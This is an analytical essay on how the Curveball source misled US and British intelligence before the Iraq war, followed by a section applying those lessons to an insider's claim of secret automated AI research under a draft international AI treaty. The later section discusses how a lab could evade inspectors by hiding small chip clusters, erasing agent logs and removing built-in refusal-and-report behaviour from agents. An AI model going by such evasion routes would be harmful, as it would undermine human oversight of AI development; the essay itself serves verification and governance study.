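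In 2011, Kundnani, a writer on German foreign policy, described other possible reasons, drawing on a book by the journalist Bob Drogin. Curveball had told the BND that Iraq was using German equipment to develop biological weapons. German companies had already been involved in making chemical weapons in Libya and Iraq, and the chancellor's intelligence director, Ernst Uhrlau, panicked at the thought of another such case. Curveball's handler also resented US intelligence. He told his superiors that Curveball was anti-American, which gave them an excuse to turn down the request for an interview.

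The BND also had more ordinary reasons to guard Curveball closely. A CIA email of early 2003 warned that if his identity came out, "the family he left in Iraq will be killed". Intelligence services also tend to guard a good source because he gives them something to trade.

Joschka Fischer, then the German foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Germany did not want to withhold information about possible weapons from an ally, or to supply propaganda for a war it opposed. Ministers therefore decided that the BND should hand over everything it had, with a warning that nobody could verify the claims. The German officials responsible for Curveball gave a similar account in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005). They said they had told the Americans that his information was "not proven", and were shocked when President Bush and Powell used it.

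Germany had good reason to distance itself from Curveball by the time these officials spoke, but it had sent mixed signals before the war. On 20 December 2002 the BND again refused access to him but allowed the United States to use his information publicly as long as it protected the source. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, later said the agency took this permission as a sign that Germany had confidence in the reports. But a service can let an ally use a report at the ally's own risk. About a month later, CIA officers told McLaughlin's office that the BND "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". The BND went on paying Curveball until 2008, four years after the CIA withdrew his reports.

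Kundnani argues that the refusal unintentionally strengthened the case for war by keeping the Americans from seeing how weak the claims were. This is plausible, though Kundnani accepts that nobody can know what an earlier interview would have changed. In 2002 CIA interviewers would not have had his travel records to confront him with, but they could have asked about the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf.

### What the Defense Department did with the reports

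Curveball spoke to the BND in English and Arabic. The Germans summarized what he said in German, and the DIA then translated the summaries into English, according to Prados. CIA analysts worked from those translations.

MI6 also received Curveball's information through the BND. When it finally questioned him itself, after the war, it learned that the earlier reports had got at least one important technical detail wrong. The mobile units he described would have produced a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. His story was false anyway, but the reports had made it more alarming than the version he told. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Lord Butler's official review, which concluded that if MI6 had been able to question him from 2000, Britain would have lost its main evidence that Iraq held recently made biological agent.

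The DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which circulated the reports in Washington, did nothing to find out whether Curveball was truthful. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. The service considered a source valid if analysts found the information credible. But analysts could not find out from their desks whether Curveball had ever worked on a mobile unit.

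The BND's refusal made checking harder but did not justify doing nothing. The CIA's clandestine service routinely tries to assess sources it cannot meet, and the *Case Study* notes that collecting officers can often learn something useful about another service's source. When a CIA unit complained on 11 February 2003 that nobody had vetted Curveball, a Defense HUMINT division chief wrote that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that the source might be unreliable, and a colleague replied that the "CIA is up to their old tricks".

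Officers in both organisations also had poor incentives. The WMD Commission found that the CIA and Defense HUMINT rewarded case officers mainly for the number of sources they recruited, partly because quality is hard to measure. This encouraged officers to recruit people who were easy to approach but often had no direct knowledge of anything important. Defense HUMINT had not recruited Curveball, but it must have welcomed almost 100 reports from him on a high-priority subject, and an officer who investigated him properly would have risked losing that reporting.

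### Warnings before the October 2002 estimate

The first American warning came from the official who met Curveball in May 2000. The official noticed that Curveball spoke good English and thought he had a hangover, even though Curveball had known about the appointment in advance. The official mentioned this informally to CIA colleagues, and it reached the biological weapons analysts at the agency's Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation, and Arms Control Center (WINPAC). Nobody seems to have put it in writing for CIA supervisors until 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech.

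By early 2001 the BND was reporting that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The CIA's clandestine service shared these messages with WINPAC but not with analysts at other agencies. The foreign service that pointed out inconsistencies in his reports in April 2002 also told the CIA that it was "not convinced that Curveball is a wholly reliable source", but continued to support him officially.

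The bluntest warning about Curveball came at a lunch in late September or early October 2002. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, had asked a BND representative for a meeting with Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German replied that this would be a waste of time because Curveball was "crazy" and had suffered a nervous breakdown. He also said he worried that Curveball was a fabricator, and added that the BND would deny all this if asked, to avoid embarrassment.

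Heavy drinking and missed appointments make a source difficult to manage but are weak evidence that he is lying. The inconsistencies were better evidence, and so was the opinion of a German who had sat in on the debriefings. Drumheller says he passed that opinion to the CIA's operations chief, to his own staff and to WINPAC. But it was easy to overlook because he did not issue a formal warning that every reader of the reports would have seen. He had no idea then how much depended on Curveball.

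WINPAC's analysts knew about the earlier warnings but still trusted him. They had already used his reports to raise their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons, so accepting the doubts would have meant reopening their own work. The schedule for the October 2002 estimate left them little time for that. A senator requested it on 9 September and wanted it within three weeks, although such papers normally take several months. The agencies held one very long meeting instead of the usual several rounds of comments. Those attending did not know how heavily the judgement on biological weapons relied on one source.

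Readers of the estimate saw even less of the uncertainty. Officials had been preparing a separate public paper on Iraq's weapons, and when they tried to make the two texts consistent, phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the main judgements. More time might have let someone ask who the sources were, although the officials and analysts who drafted the estimate thought it would probably not have changed their conclusions.

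### The dispute of 19 December 2002

In December, CIA officials learned that the president or another senior official would soon give a speech about Iraq's weapons. McLaughlin's executive assistant called a meeting for 19 December to settle how far the agency trusted Curveball. Margaret Henoch, who headed the group in Drumheller's division that dealt with Germany, argued against relying on him, while a WINPAC biological weapons analyst defended him. Both later described the exchange as fairly heated.

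Henoch said that nobody had vetted Curveball properly and that the CIA could not meet him. She also repeated what the BND representative had told Drumheller. She found it suspicious that Curveball had been more helpful when he needed to settle in Germany and had reported less after receiving the German equivalent of a green card. She thought the facts analysts had confirmed showed only that he knew certain places.

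The analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. She also doubted that Henoch knew the reports well enough to judge him.

The analyst knew the reports better, but years of reading them could not answer Henoch's question, which was whether Curveball had seen what he described. Henoch's own evidence was far from conclusive. A source may report less because he has told everything he knows, and the German's private remarks were second-hand. She had also written before the meeting that Curveball might have been "embellishing, a bit", which is much milder than calling him a fabricator. But even without proof that he was lying, her doubts were enough to show that the agency should not present his story as well established.

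The executive assistant later told the WMD Commission that he had regarded the analyst as the "master" of the Curveball case and had looked to her for answers. In his memorandum of the meeting, he listed the reasons for believing Curveball and played down Henoch's objections, though he did mention that the BND might be "downgrading its own evaluation" of Curveball. He sent the draft to the analyst, and apparently to nobody else.

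Henoch said that she and Drumheller also took their concerns to James Pavitt, the CIA's operations chief, within a day or so. By her account, Pavitt told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should. Pavitt did not remember the meeting, but said he would have agreed that it was the analysts' decision. Defense HUMINT had taken the same view. The analysts drew confidence from the BND's official support. As a result, nobody in the US government had both the duty to find out whether Curveball had worked on mobile laboratories and the authority to stop others from using his reports in the meantime.

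### Preparing Powell's speech

Powell tried hard to remove weak material from his speech. Starting on 29 January 2003, his staff spent days reviewing it with CIA officers at the agency's headquarters. Two days before the review began, the CIA's station in Germany had warned headquarters that the BND could not verify Curveball's reports. It called him "problematical" and urged "the most serious consideration" before anyone used him on such an important subject.

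Henoch told the commission that she "couldn't believe" the draft speech relied on Curveball, and that she edited the wording. Drumheller said he crossed out the passages based on Curveball. By 3 February the CIA was treating Curveball partly as a publicity problem. That day McLaughlin's assistant asked Drumheller to find out where Curveball was and how Germany might react in the days after the speech. The assistant explained that the agency wanted to avoid "unwelcome surprises", such as Curveball talking to journalists.

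Attendees at the same meetings missed another error. A Defense HUMINT division chief who attended on 2 and 3 February knew that his service had warned against a source from the Iraqi National Congress. He did not realise that the speech used this source's report, because nobody had told him where the information came from. Powell then told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of the mobile laboratories. The eyewitness was Curveball, and one of the other sources was the Iraqi National Congress source, whom Defense HUMINT had labelled a fabricator nine months before.

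### Who warned whom

The CIA's former leaders disagree about what they knew. The table gives the main accounts in the *Case Study* and Prados.

| Occasion | Drumheller's account | Tenet's or McLaughlin's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch with the BND representative, autumn 2002 | The German said that Curveball might be a fabricator | Tenet wrote that the German later denied this, and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify |
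| BND letter of 20 December 2002 | Not recorded | Tenet wrote that the letter went to Drumheller and that he himself never saw it. He had heard only that Germany had cleared the use of the material |
| Meeting with McLaughlin, late January or early February 2003 | He told McLaughlin that Curveball could be a fabricator. McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and his calendar did not show one |
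| Telephone call with Tenet, 4 February 2003 | He said that the German reporting had problems. Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted | Tenet said he had called to get a telephone number and that they did not discuss Curveball |

Henoch remembered Drumheller describing the conversation with McLaughlin shortly afterwards, and Pavitt also remembered him mentioning it. Since both heard about it from Drumheller, neither can confirm what he told McLaughlin, but Henoch's memory makes it less likely that Drumheller invented the conversation after the war. A third officer recalled Drumheller telling him at the time that the Germans thought Curveball was a "flake", and said he had emailed the concerns to one of McLaughlin's aides.

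McLaughlin reasonably argued that if the German had really called Curveball a fabricator, CIA officers should have issued a formal notice at once. He could not understand why they had let so many chances pass. Nobody had objected when the October estimate appeared, or when the CIA later showed Curveball photographs of the captured trailers. But McLaughlin remembered his assistant mentioning some problems with Curveball. He also remembered asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February 2003 and receiving strong assurances. He probably would not have asked if he had heard no doubts.

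Everyone involved had a reputation to protect. Tenet and McLaughlin had approved the intelligence in the speech. Drumheller wrote a memoir about the affair. His obituary, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tyler S Drumheller CIA officer 63* (2015), says he was best known publicly for helping to expose it. Pavitt told reporters that there had been "yelling and screaming about this guy", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence report sparks CIA feud* (2005). But he said he had not passed his own doubts to Tenet, because he learned only after the invasion how important Curveball was.

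The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard the doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard them in full. It observed that officers criticised Curveball less sharply in writing than in conversation, and less sharply still as the matter moved up the agency. Its account seems the best reading of the evidence, and it explains why an investigator should ask for the first written version of any warning and be wary of a summary by someone who had already decided to trust the source.

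### Whether politicians pressed the analysts

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement about Iraq's weapons. Every analyst it questioned denied changing a conclusion for that reason. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation held his own confidential interviews and reached the same conclusion. He said Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but he was referring to the number of papers senior officials wanted from them.

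Critics thought that such findings let the Bush administration off too lightly. In *Correcting the Record*, a reply to Tenet's memoir, Drumheller wrote that the administration took office with the idea of attacking Iraq and then manipulated intelligence to suit that aim. Kundnani agreed that parts of the administration were willing to distort intelligence to make the case for war. Prados noted reports that two White House officials, Lewis Libby and Stephen Hadley, were intent on getting particular charges into Powell's speech.

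Much of this criticism concerns how policymakers used the intelligence they received, which the president had not authorised the commission to investigate. Officials could have misused the October estimate even if nobody had pressed analysts to change it.

The commission's answer to the narrower question relied heavily on what analysts said about themselves. An analyst who had given in to pressure might not want to admit it, or might not have noticed. The National Intelligence Officer for the Near East described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts had come to see war as inevitable. An Energy Department analyst said that his department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The official who had met Curveball put the concerns in writing on 4 February 2003, and a CIA manager replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had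 said, according to the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report. People may stop checking a source if they believe the answer no longer matters, even if nobody orders them to stop.

The dates favour the commission's view, at least on biological weapons. US agencies began to raise their estimate of the Iraqi threat in early 2000, when Curveball's first reports arrived and before Bush was elected. The later political climate may have made analysts less willing to reconsider, but it cannot explain why they initially believed him.

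Pressure also came from inside the agencies. WINPAC analysts said their managers rewarded judgements that fitted the accepted view and discouraged those that did not. In a 2004 staff survey, 17% of WINPAC analysts said some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The figure for the CIA's whole analytical directorate was 23%, so the problem extended beyond the people who worked on Iraq.

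### Why the corrections took so long

A fabrication notice warns readers that a source invents information, but withdrawing the reports he has already supplied requires a separate recall. Defense HUMINT issued a notice about the Iraqi National Congress source in May 2002, about three months after first debriefing him, but it did not recall his report on mobile laboratories or attach the warning to it. An analyst who found the report in a database had to remember the notice and realise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. Analysts were using the report again by July, and it later appeared in the October estimate, the president's daily briefings and Powell's speech.

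When the WMD Commission finished its work in March 2005, nobody had recalled or corrected the report of the asylum seeker who had recanted in October 2003.

The CIA corrected itself faster over the forged Niger documents. It had failed for months to examine them, but it recalled the three reports based on them in early April 2003, about a month after the IAEA exposed the forgery. Because the IAEA, an outside body, had already made the error public, the CIA had little to gain by waiting.

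With Curveball, managers had more freedom to delay. Tenet received a briefing on the evidence against him on 4 February 2004, but the recall came only in late May. The CIA's inspector general gave three reasons for the delay:

- Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work first.
- The agency was still trying to question Curveball itself.
- WINPAC's managers could not settle a strong disagreement among their own analysts.

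Managers feared disowning the source and then finding that his story was true. That was a respectable reason not to call him a liar in October, but the agency could still have warned readers of his reports that it had serious doubts and was investigating. A former WINPAC analyst gave a less flattering explanation, saying that managers worried about how backing down would look to the CIA's leaders and to policymakers.

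Withdrawing a source's reports does not by itself correct the papers that other people have based on them. By March 2005, ten months after Curveball's reports were recalled, WINPAC had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. The analysts who pressed for a correction suffered for it. One had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director "read the riot act" to him, accused him of "making waves" and of being biased, and later had him leave WINPAC. An analyst who wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical weapons said managers had told him to leave too.

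### Britain's review of its own sources

Lord Butler's review, published in July 2004, examined MI6's main sources on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Two of them had supplied about two-thirds of the reports that MI6 circulated in 2002. The Iraq Inquiry summarises most of what the review found.

| Source | Finding in July 2004 |
|---|---|
| First dominant source | Accurate on some important issues, but could only repeat what others told him about weapons production and stocks |
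| Second dominant source | Established and trusted. MI6 had come to have serious doubts about a new sub-source he quoted |
| New source "on trial" | MI6 had withdrawn both of his reports |
| Two further main sources | Still regarded as reliable |
| Curveball, through the BND | Seriously flawed on the production of biological agent |

MI6 still fully trusted two of its five main sources and trusted a third on some subjects. The two reliable sources' reports were less worrying than the others. Five sources are too few to show that alarming reports are usually wrong. But a government looking for evidence of a threat will give more attention to alarming reports, so they need at least as much checking as the rest.

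The second dominant source shows why a good record can mislead. Others had confirmed his earlier information on different subjects. That was a fair reason to trust what he saw himself, but it could not show that his new sub-source was truthful. MI6 did warn its readers that the sub-source had links to Iraqi opposition groups.

The new source's reports arrived in September 2002, while the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. MI6 considered the first report too sensitive to show to the chemical weapons experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the review's finding that withholding it led to a stronger statement in the dossier than the intelligence justified. Withholding it also deprived MI6 of people who could have helped judge the source. After the war, MI6 found the man who had supposedly supplied the information, and he denied supplying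 it.

MI6 withdrew these two reports in July 2003, well before the CIA recalled Curveball's, but few people heard about it. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said he learned of the withdrawal that September, when MI6 asked if it could show the reports to a parliamentary committee. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the committee's report did not mention the withdrawal. Tony Blair and the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, said they found out only through the Butler review, a year after the withdrawal.

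Britain avoided one American mistake, because MI6 received the discredited report from the Iraqi National Congress source but never issued it. But MI6 was slower than the CIA to withdraw Curveball's reporting. The Foreign Office minister Baroness Symons (2004) did not tell Parliament until October 2004 that MI6 had formally withdrawn it, along with the intelligence behind the dossier's claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

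One witness told Butler that the trouble began with a reorganisation in the mid-1990s. Until then, the MI6 officers who checked the quality of reports worked separately from those who produced them. Afterwards, both groups worked for the same team leader, who had to deliver results, and many of the checkers were fairly junior. The head of MI6 defended the change but agreed that the service had been short of experienced staff and under pressure to produce more on Iraq from mid-2002.

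### Later reforms and whether they work

The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) describes the government's response to Butler's report, which has the same main title. MI6 appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of its reporting and the evaluation of sources. The intelligence agencies agreed on standard terms for describing sources and a way to show sensitive reports to more experts. The government also enlarged the staff who write joint assessments by about a third and gave them a permanent team to challenge drafts.

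In the United States, Defense HUMINT began reissuing a fabricator's reports with a warning attached. Agencies that collect intelligence now had to confirm that their sources were reliable before an estimate could use them. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence required analysts at all the agencies to identify and describe the sources behind their main judgements.

Some of these changes address faults that misled Powell. An analyst who sees a fabrication warning when opening a report no longer has to remember a separate notice. If the October 2002 estimate had been required to describe its sources, it would have been hard to hide how much came from Curveball. The WMD Commission thought that by March 2005 new estimates were already more open about weak sources and gaps.

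There is less reason to think that rules alone will make officers check their sources properly. MI6 had thoroughly revised its evaluation process between 1999 and 2001, but did not have enough staff to apply it to every case. The CIA also already had a validation system before the war, but the commission found that officers sometimes treated it as "checking the boxes". Defense HUMINT was still calling itself a conduit in 2005. The commission doubted that its broader reforms would be enough to change the culture there or at WINPAC. It also found that agencies still had no electronic way to trace which papers and briefings had used a particular source.

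Official accounts of the reforms mostly list new posts and procedures, which is weak evidence that fewer false reports get through. A better measure would be the time between the first serious doubt about a source and a warning to everyone who has read the reports. For Curveball, that time was about 20 months, from Drumheller's lunch to the recall. Intelligence agencies rarely publish such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the next warning would come sooner.

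## Judging an insider's claim of secret automated AI research

No international agreement against AI research is in force, so no inspector has had to judge an insider's claim of a violation. Researchers have drafted such an agreement and studied how governments could enforce one, and they expect insiders to supply much of the evidence. An insider reporting a secret project would probably describe computers, software and the intentions of a few managers. Investigators could check these claims in the same order as Kamel's or Curveball's, though often with less physical evidence.

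### What the proposals would prohibit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation, and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

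Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor training runs above 10²². Any cluster of AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

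Better methods allow developers to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so limits on chips would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds every year. Their draft therefore also prohibits some research, including work on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored facilities. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

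In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls work that an agreement would prohibit "restricted research." In automated AI research, AI systems do much of the work of human researchers. Companies already do this legally, but an agreement could make some of it restricted research.

### The evidence insiders would provide

The draft treaty would protect employees, suppliers, officials and others who report violations in good faith. Governments could not punish them, confidentiality agreements would not prevent them from reporting, and they and their families could get asylum. US and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on similar ones.

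The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee these interviews to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign pressure but could ruin the interview, since few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. UNSCOM had a similar problem when it questioned Major Ezzeddin in front of Kamel.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a safer arrangement in which a company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building controlled by the inspectors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell which employees had reported something. Employees could also use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about their own work. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice that a declaration was false.

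Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three of six possible ways to verify an agreement. The other three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and most of that technology is not ready. Scher lists 28 methods and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also thought whistleblower programs and interviews were likely to be effective. Scher wrote or co-wrote three of the four works, so their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than they appear.

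Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs and interviews "unclear" because it depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. They are unsure that rewards and protection would overcome a determined effort to choose loyal staff and limit what each person knows. Scher is also uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on research. None of these researchers tested their proposals on a real or simulated secret AI project.

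### How automation reduces the number of witnesses

Large AI models have needed many people. Baker and colleagues counted the names that developers listed as contributors to three of them.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out people such as data centre staff, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many people might know about a violation.

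A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one reports it is 94% with 287 people, 18% with 20, and 5% with five. The real chances would probably be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can replace some of these people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Its researchers also needed to consult one another less. Attendance fell at the regular sessions where teams helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who asks an agent for help does not have to explain the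 experiment to someone on another team who might later become a witness.

OpenAI still had many human witnesses to its work. People set its research priorities, and over the previous six months they had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Baker and colleagues expect that even with full automation, some people would have to lead the organisation and build and maintain its data centres.

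But these people would know different things. A technician can say where the chips are without knowing what they compute. As AI agents replace researchers, many people may still know about the hardware, but very few may know what it is used for.

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone would then have to remove this behaviour before starting a secret project, and that person could become a witness. Investigators would need to treat the agents' reports with care. Copies of one model could all make the same mistake, so matching reports from 1,000 copies would be closer to one source than to 1,000 independent sources.

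### What evidence the research would leave

Inspectors could compare the number of AI chips a lab had received with the number it could account for, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because so few companies can make the chips. If a lab had received 5,000 chips and could show inspectors only 4,000, it would have to account for the other 1,000. The gap would be good evidence of hidden hardware, but inspectors could not tell from it what the hardware was doing.

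Larger data centres are easier for investigators to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

Much useful research needs even less computing power. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. Iraq's botulinum team was also hard to detect because it was small. Unlike the Iraqi work, a computer experiment leaves no bacteria or toxin behind, and a chip looks the same whether it has run restricted research or a weather forecast.

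However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its best ideas. If it ran those tests on a monitored cluster, inspectors might notice an unfamiliar training method in the code.

A failed search is therefore stronger evidence against some claims than others. Suppose investigators think a claim is 50% likely to be true. If the claim describes a cluster of 10,000 chips, which they would find nine times out of ten, failing to find it should lower their estimate to about 9%. If it describes eight chips, which they would have only a 2% chance of finding, their estimate should stay close to 50%.

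Other records could help, though each has weaknesses.

**Power use.** A large cluster needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the power used by known chips and checking whether the declared work could account for it. This might expose undeclared work on a known cluster, but the building's total power use would reveal little about a switch from permitted to restricted work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted the use of a class of models called Astra for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power that certain training workloads devoted to Astra fell by 59.2%, while the power they devoted to other models rose by 17.2%. The total hardly changed, so an electricity meter would probably not have shown the switch.

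**Computing logs** can record which agents ran, what instructions they received and what they produced. OpenAI drew on such logs for its September figures, which include estimates of how much of its agents' output went on planning, coding or monitoring experiments. But the lab controls the logs and could delete or alter them. Scher suggests that labs could keep a digitally signed record of their code, which would make later changes easier to detect.

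An investigator can run code to check whether it does what an insider says. A successful run would show that the method works, as US contractors supposedly showed for Curveball's design, but it would not show that the lab had used the method.

Forging a company's spending records would require help from outside suppliers, who issue some of the bills for chips, electricity and construction. But a large company could hide a small project in its ordinary budget.

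### One engineer's claim, step by step

Suppose an agreement like the 2025 draft is in force. An engineer leaves an AI lab and tells the treaty's inspectors that the lab is secretly running thousands of research agents on an undeclared cluster of about 1,000 chips. The engineer says that the agents are developing better training methods and that the lab's leaders know about the work. This account contains at least four claims.

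| Claim | Access needed | Records that would confirm it | Innocent explanations | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has an undeclared cluster | Work at the site, remote access to the machines or a part in buying them | Chip serial numbers missing from the inspectors' register, delivery notes and electricity bills | Another company declared it, or the chips are a kind the treaty does not cover | The same chips in the register, under monitoring throughout the period |
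| Thousands of research agents run on it | A view of the system that assigns work to the chips, or of the agents' output | Logs of agents' sessions and the code they wrote | The agents serve customers or write ordinary software | Complete logs that account for the chips' full capacity with other work |
| Their purpose is restricted research | Sight of the instructions and results, and enough expertise to understand them | Research plans, test results and new methods in the code | The work is medical research, or the authorities approved it | Full instructions and results that concern only permitted work |
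| The lab's leaders know | Presence at meetings, or direct orders | Dated messages, budget approvals and signed declarations | A team acted alone, or told the leaders that the work was legal | Records showing that the team deceived the leaders |

How much weight each of the engineer's claims deserves depends on what their job let them see. Someone who maintained the network might be very reliable about the cluster, fairly reliable about the agents and unreliable about the agents' purpose. The engineer may also call the work "undeclared" without ever having seen what the lab declared. The inspectors have the declarations and can check this themselves.

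The inspectors should ask the insider to describe the site before they reveal anything from their register. They could then ask when the cooling last failed, who repaired it and which jobs had to restart. Someone who had only read about data centres would find these questions hard to answer.

They should also ask how the engineer counted the agents. "Thousands" might mean 3,000 agents working side by side or 3,000 short sessions in a month. Because one agent can start several others and one server can run many at once, they could infer little from the count about the number of chips.

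The agents themselves would be weak evidence of a violation. A November follow-up to OpenAI's September study, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how coding agents were speeding up the company's openly acknowledged research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. An honest engineer at a law-abiding lab could therefore see agents doing a great deal of research. After a ban, heavy use of agents for general AI research would be more suspicious than it was in 2026, but permitted fields such as drug discovery could use them just as heavily.

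The inspectors could begin looking for independent evidence without alerting the lab, by checking their register and delivery records and asking the electricity company about the building's power use. A thousand H100s with their cooling would draw somewhat more than a megawatt. That load is large enough to check against the building's supply, but many factories and ordinary data centres use as much. The inspectors should then speak separately to technicians, suppliers and finance staff.

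If these checks supported the engineer's claim, a government could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Under the draft, the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. After approval, the accused country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

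Officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles during those hours, which would make it hard to remove 1,000 chips unseen. But the lab could stop the agents and erase their logs in minutes. An inspection is therefore likely to show whether the cluster exists, but much less likely to show what it was for. If the engineer had copied some logs before leaving, inspectors could compare them with the electricity company's records, which neither the engineer nor the lab controlled.

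Suppose the inspectors end up 90% sure that the undeclared cluster exists. If it does, they think there is a 90% chance that it runs thousands of research agents. If it runs them, they think there is a 50% chance that the research is restricted. If the research is restricted, they think there is a 60% chance that the leaders know. Multiplying these four probabilities gives only about a 24% chance that the whole account is true.

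The inspectors might still act on part of the insider's claim. An undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips would itself break the draft treaty, so they would have good grounds to demand an explanation and monitor the chips. They would not yet have grounds to accuse the lab's leaders of secretly building superintelligence.

### The insider's motives

**Rewards.** Baker and colleagues warn that money could attract false accusations, and suggest paying only for reports that investigators have independently confirmed. That would work better for the engineer's claim about the cluster than for the claim about its purpose, which might be impossible to confirm even if it was true. Scher and colleagues add that governments might see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

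**Asylum.** The draft's offer of asylum could encourage both true reports and invented ones, so here too protection should depend on honest cooperation.

An employee who owns shares in the lab could lose a lot of money if the accusation is believed, which makes it modestly more credible. An employee who has sold those shares and invested in a rival could profit instead. Investigators should ask for dates and amounts.

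When a dismissed employee accuses a lab, the lab may have dismissed them for reporting a violation, or they may be accusing it because they were dismissed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Such a dismissal does not establish whether the employee's claims about the company are true. A complaint written before the dispute began would be more useful than one written afterwards.

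**Fear of catastrophe.** Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret project would report it out of their own fear of superintelligence. A person who believes a project could kill everyone may reasonably report it on slight evidence. Such reports could expose real violations early, but they would also include sincere false alarms. The witness may also see danger in ambiguous work. Interviewers should separate what the witness saw from what the witness feared it would lead to.

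### Who would handle the claim

The engineer might go to a foreign government, the treaty's inspectors, a journalist or a campaign group. Each would have its own reasons to believe or doubt the account.

| Handler | Reasons to believe | Reasons to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rival government | A violation would justify sanctions or its own withdrawal from the treaty | It might have to confront a powerful country, or face scrutiny of its own labs |
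| Treaty inspectors | A discovery would show that their work matters | A false accusation could cost them cooperation, and a true one could destroy the treaty |
| Journalist | The story would be important and exclusive | An error could bring a lawsuit and damage the journalist's reputation |
| Campaign group | A violation would support its warnings | Proof of cheating might persuade the public that treaties do not work |

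These interests are a reason to ask for the engineer's own words, though they do not make any handler's report false. The warnings attached to Curveball's reports were lost as the reports passed from one agency to another.

The draft could also make circular reporting more likely. Governments would send information to the treaty's technical body, which would pass everything it received to the United States and China, while both countries ran their own investigations. If the engineer spoke to the inspectors and to one government, the same story might arrive through several channels. Anonymous reporting would make this harder to notice, because two messages from one person can seem to come from two people. The technical body could give each source a permanent code number, so that readers could recognise a repeat source without learning their name.

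### What AI company staff have disclosed

The public disclosures by AI company staff so far are poor models for a report of a secret, illegal project, because no agreement made the research illegal. But they show why it is useful to separate the claims.

In November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. Some at OpenAI reportedly thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. It could solve school-level mathematics problems, and Reuters could not verify what else it might do. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

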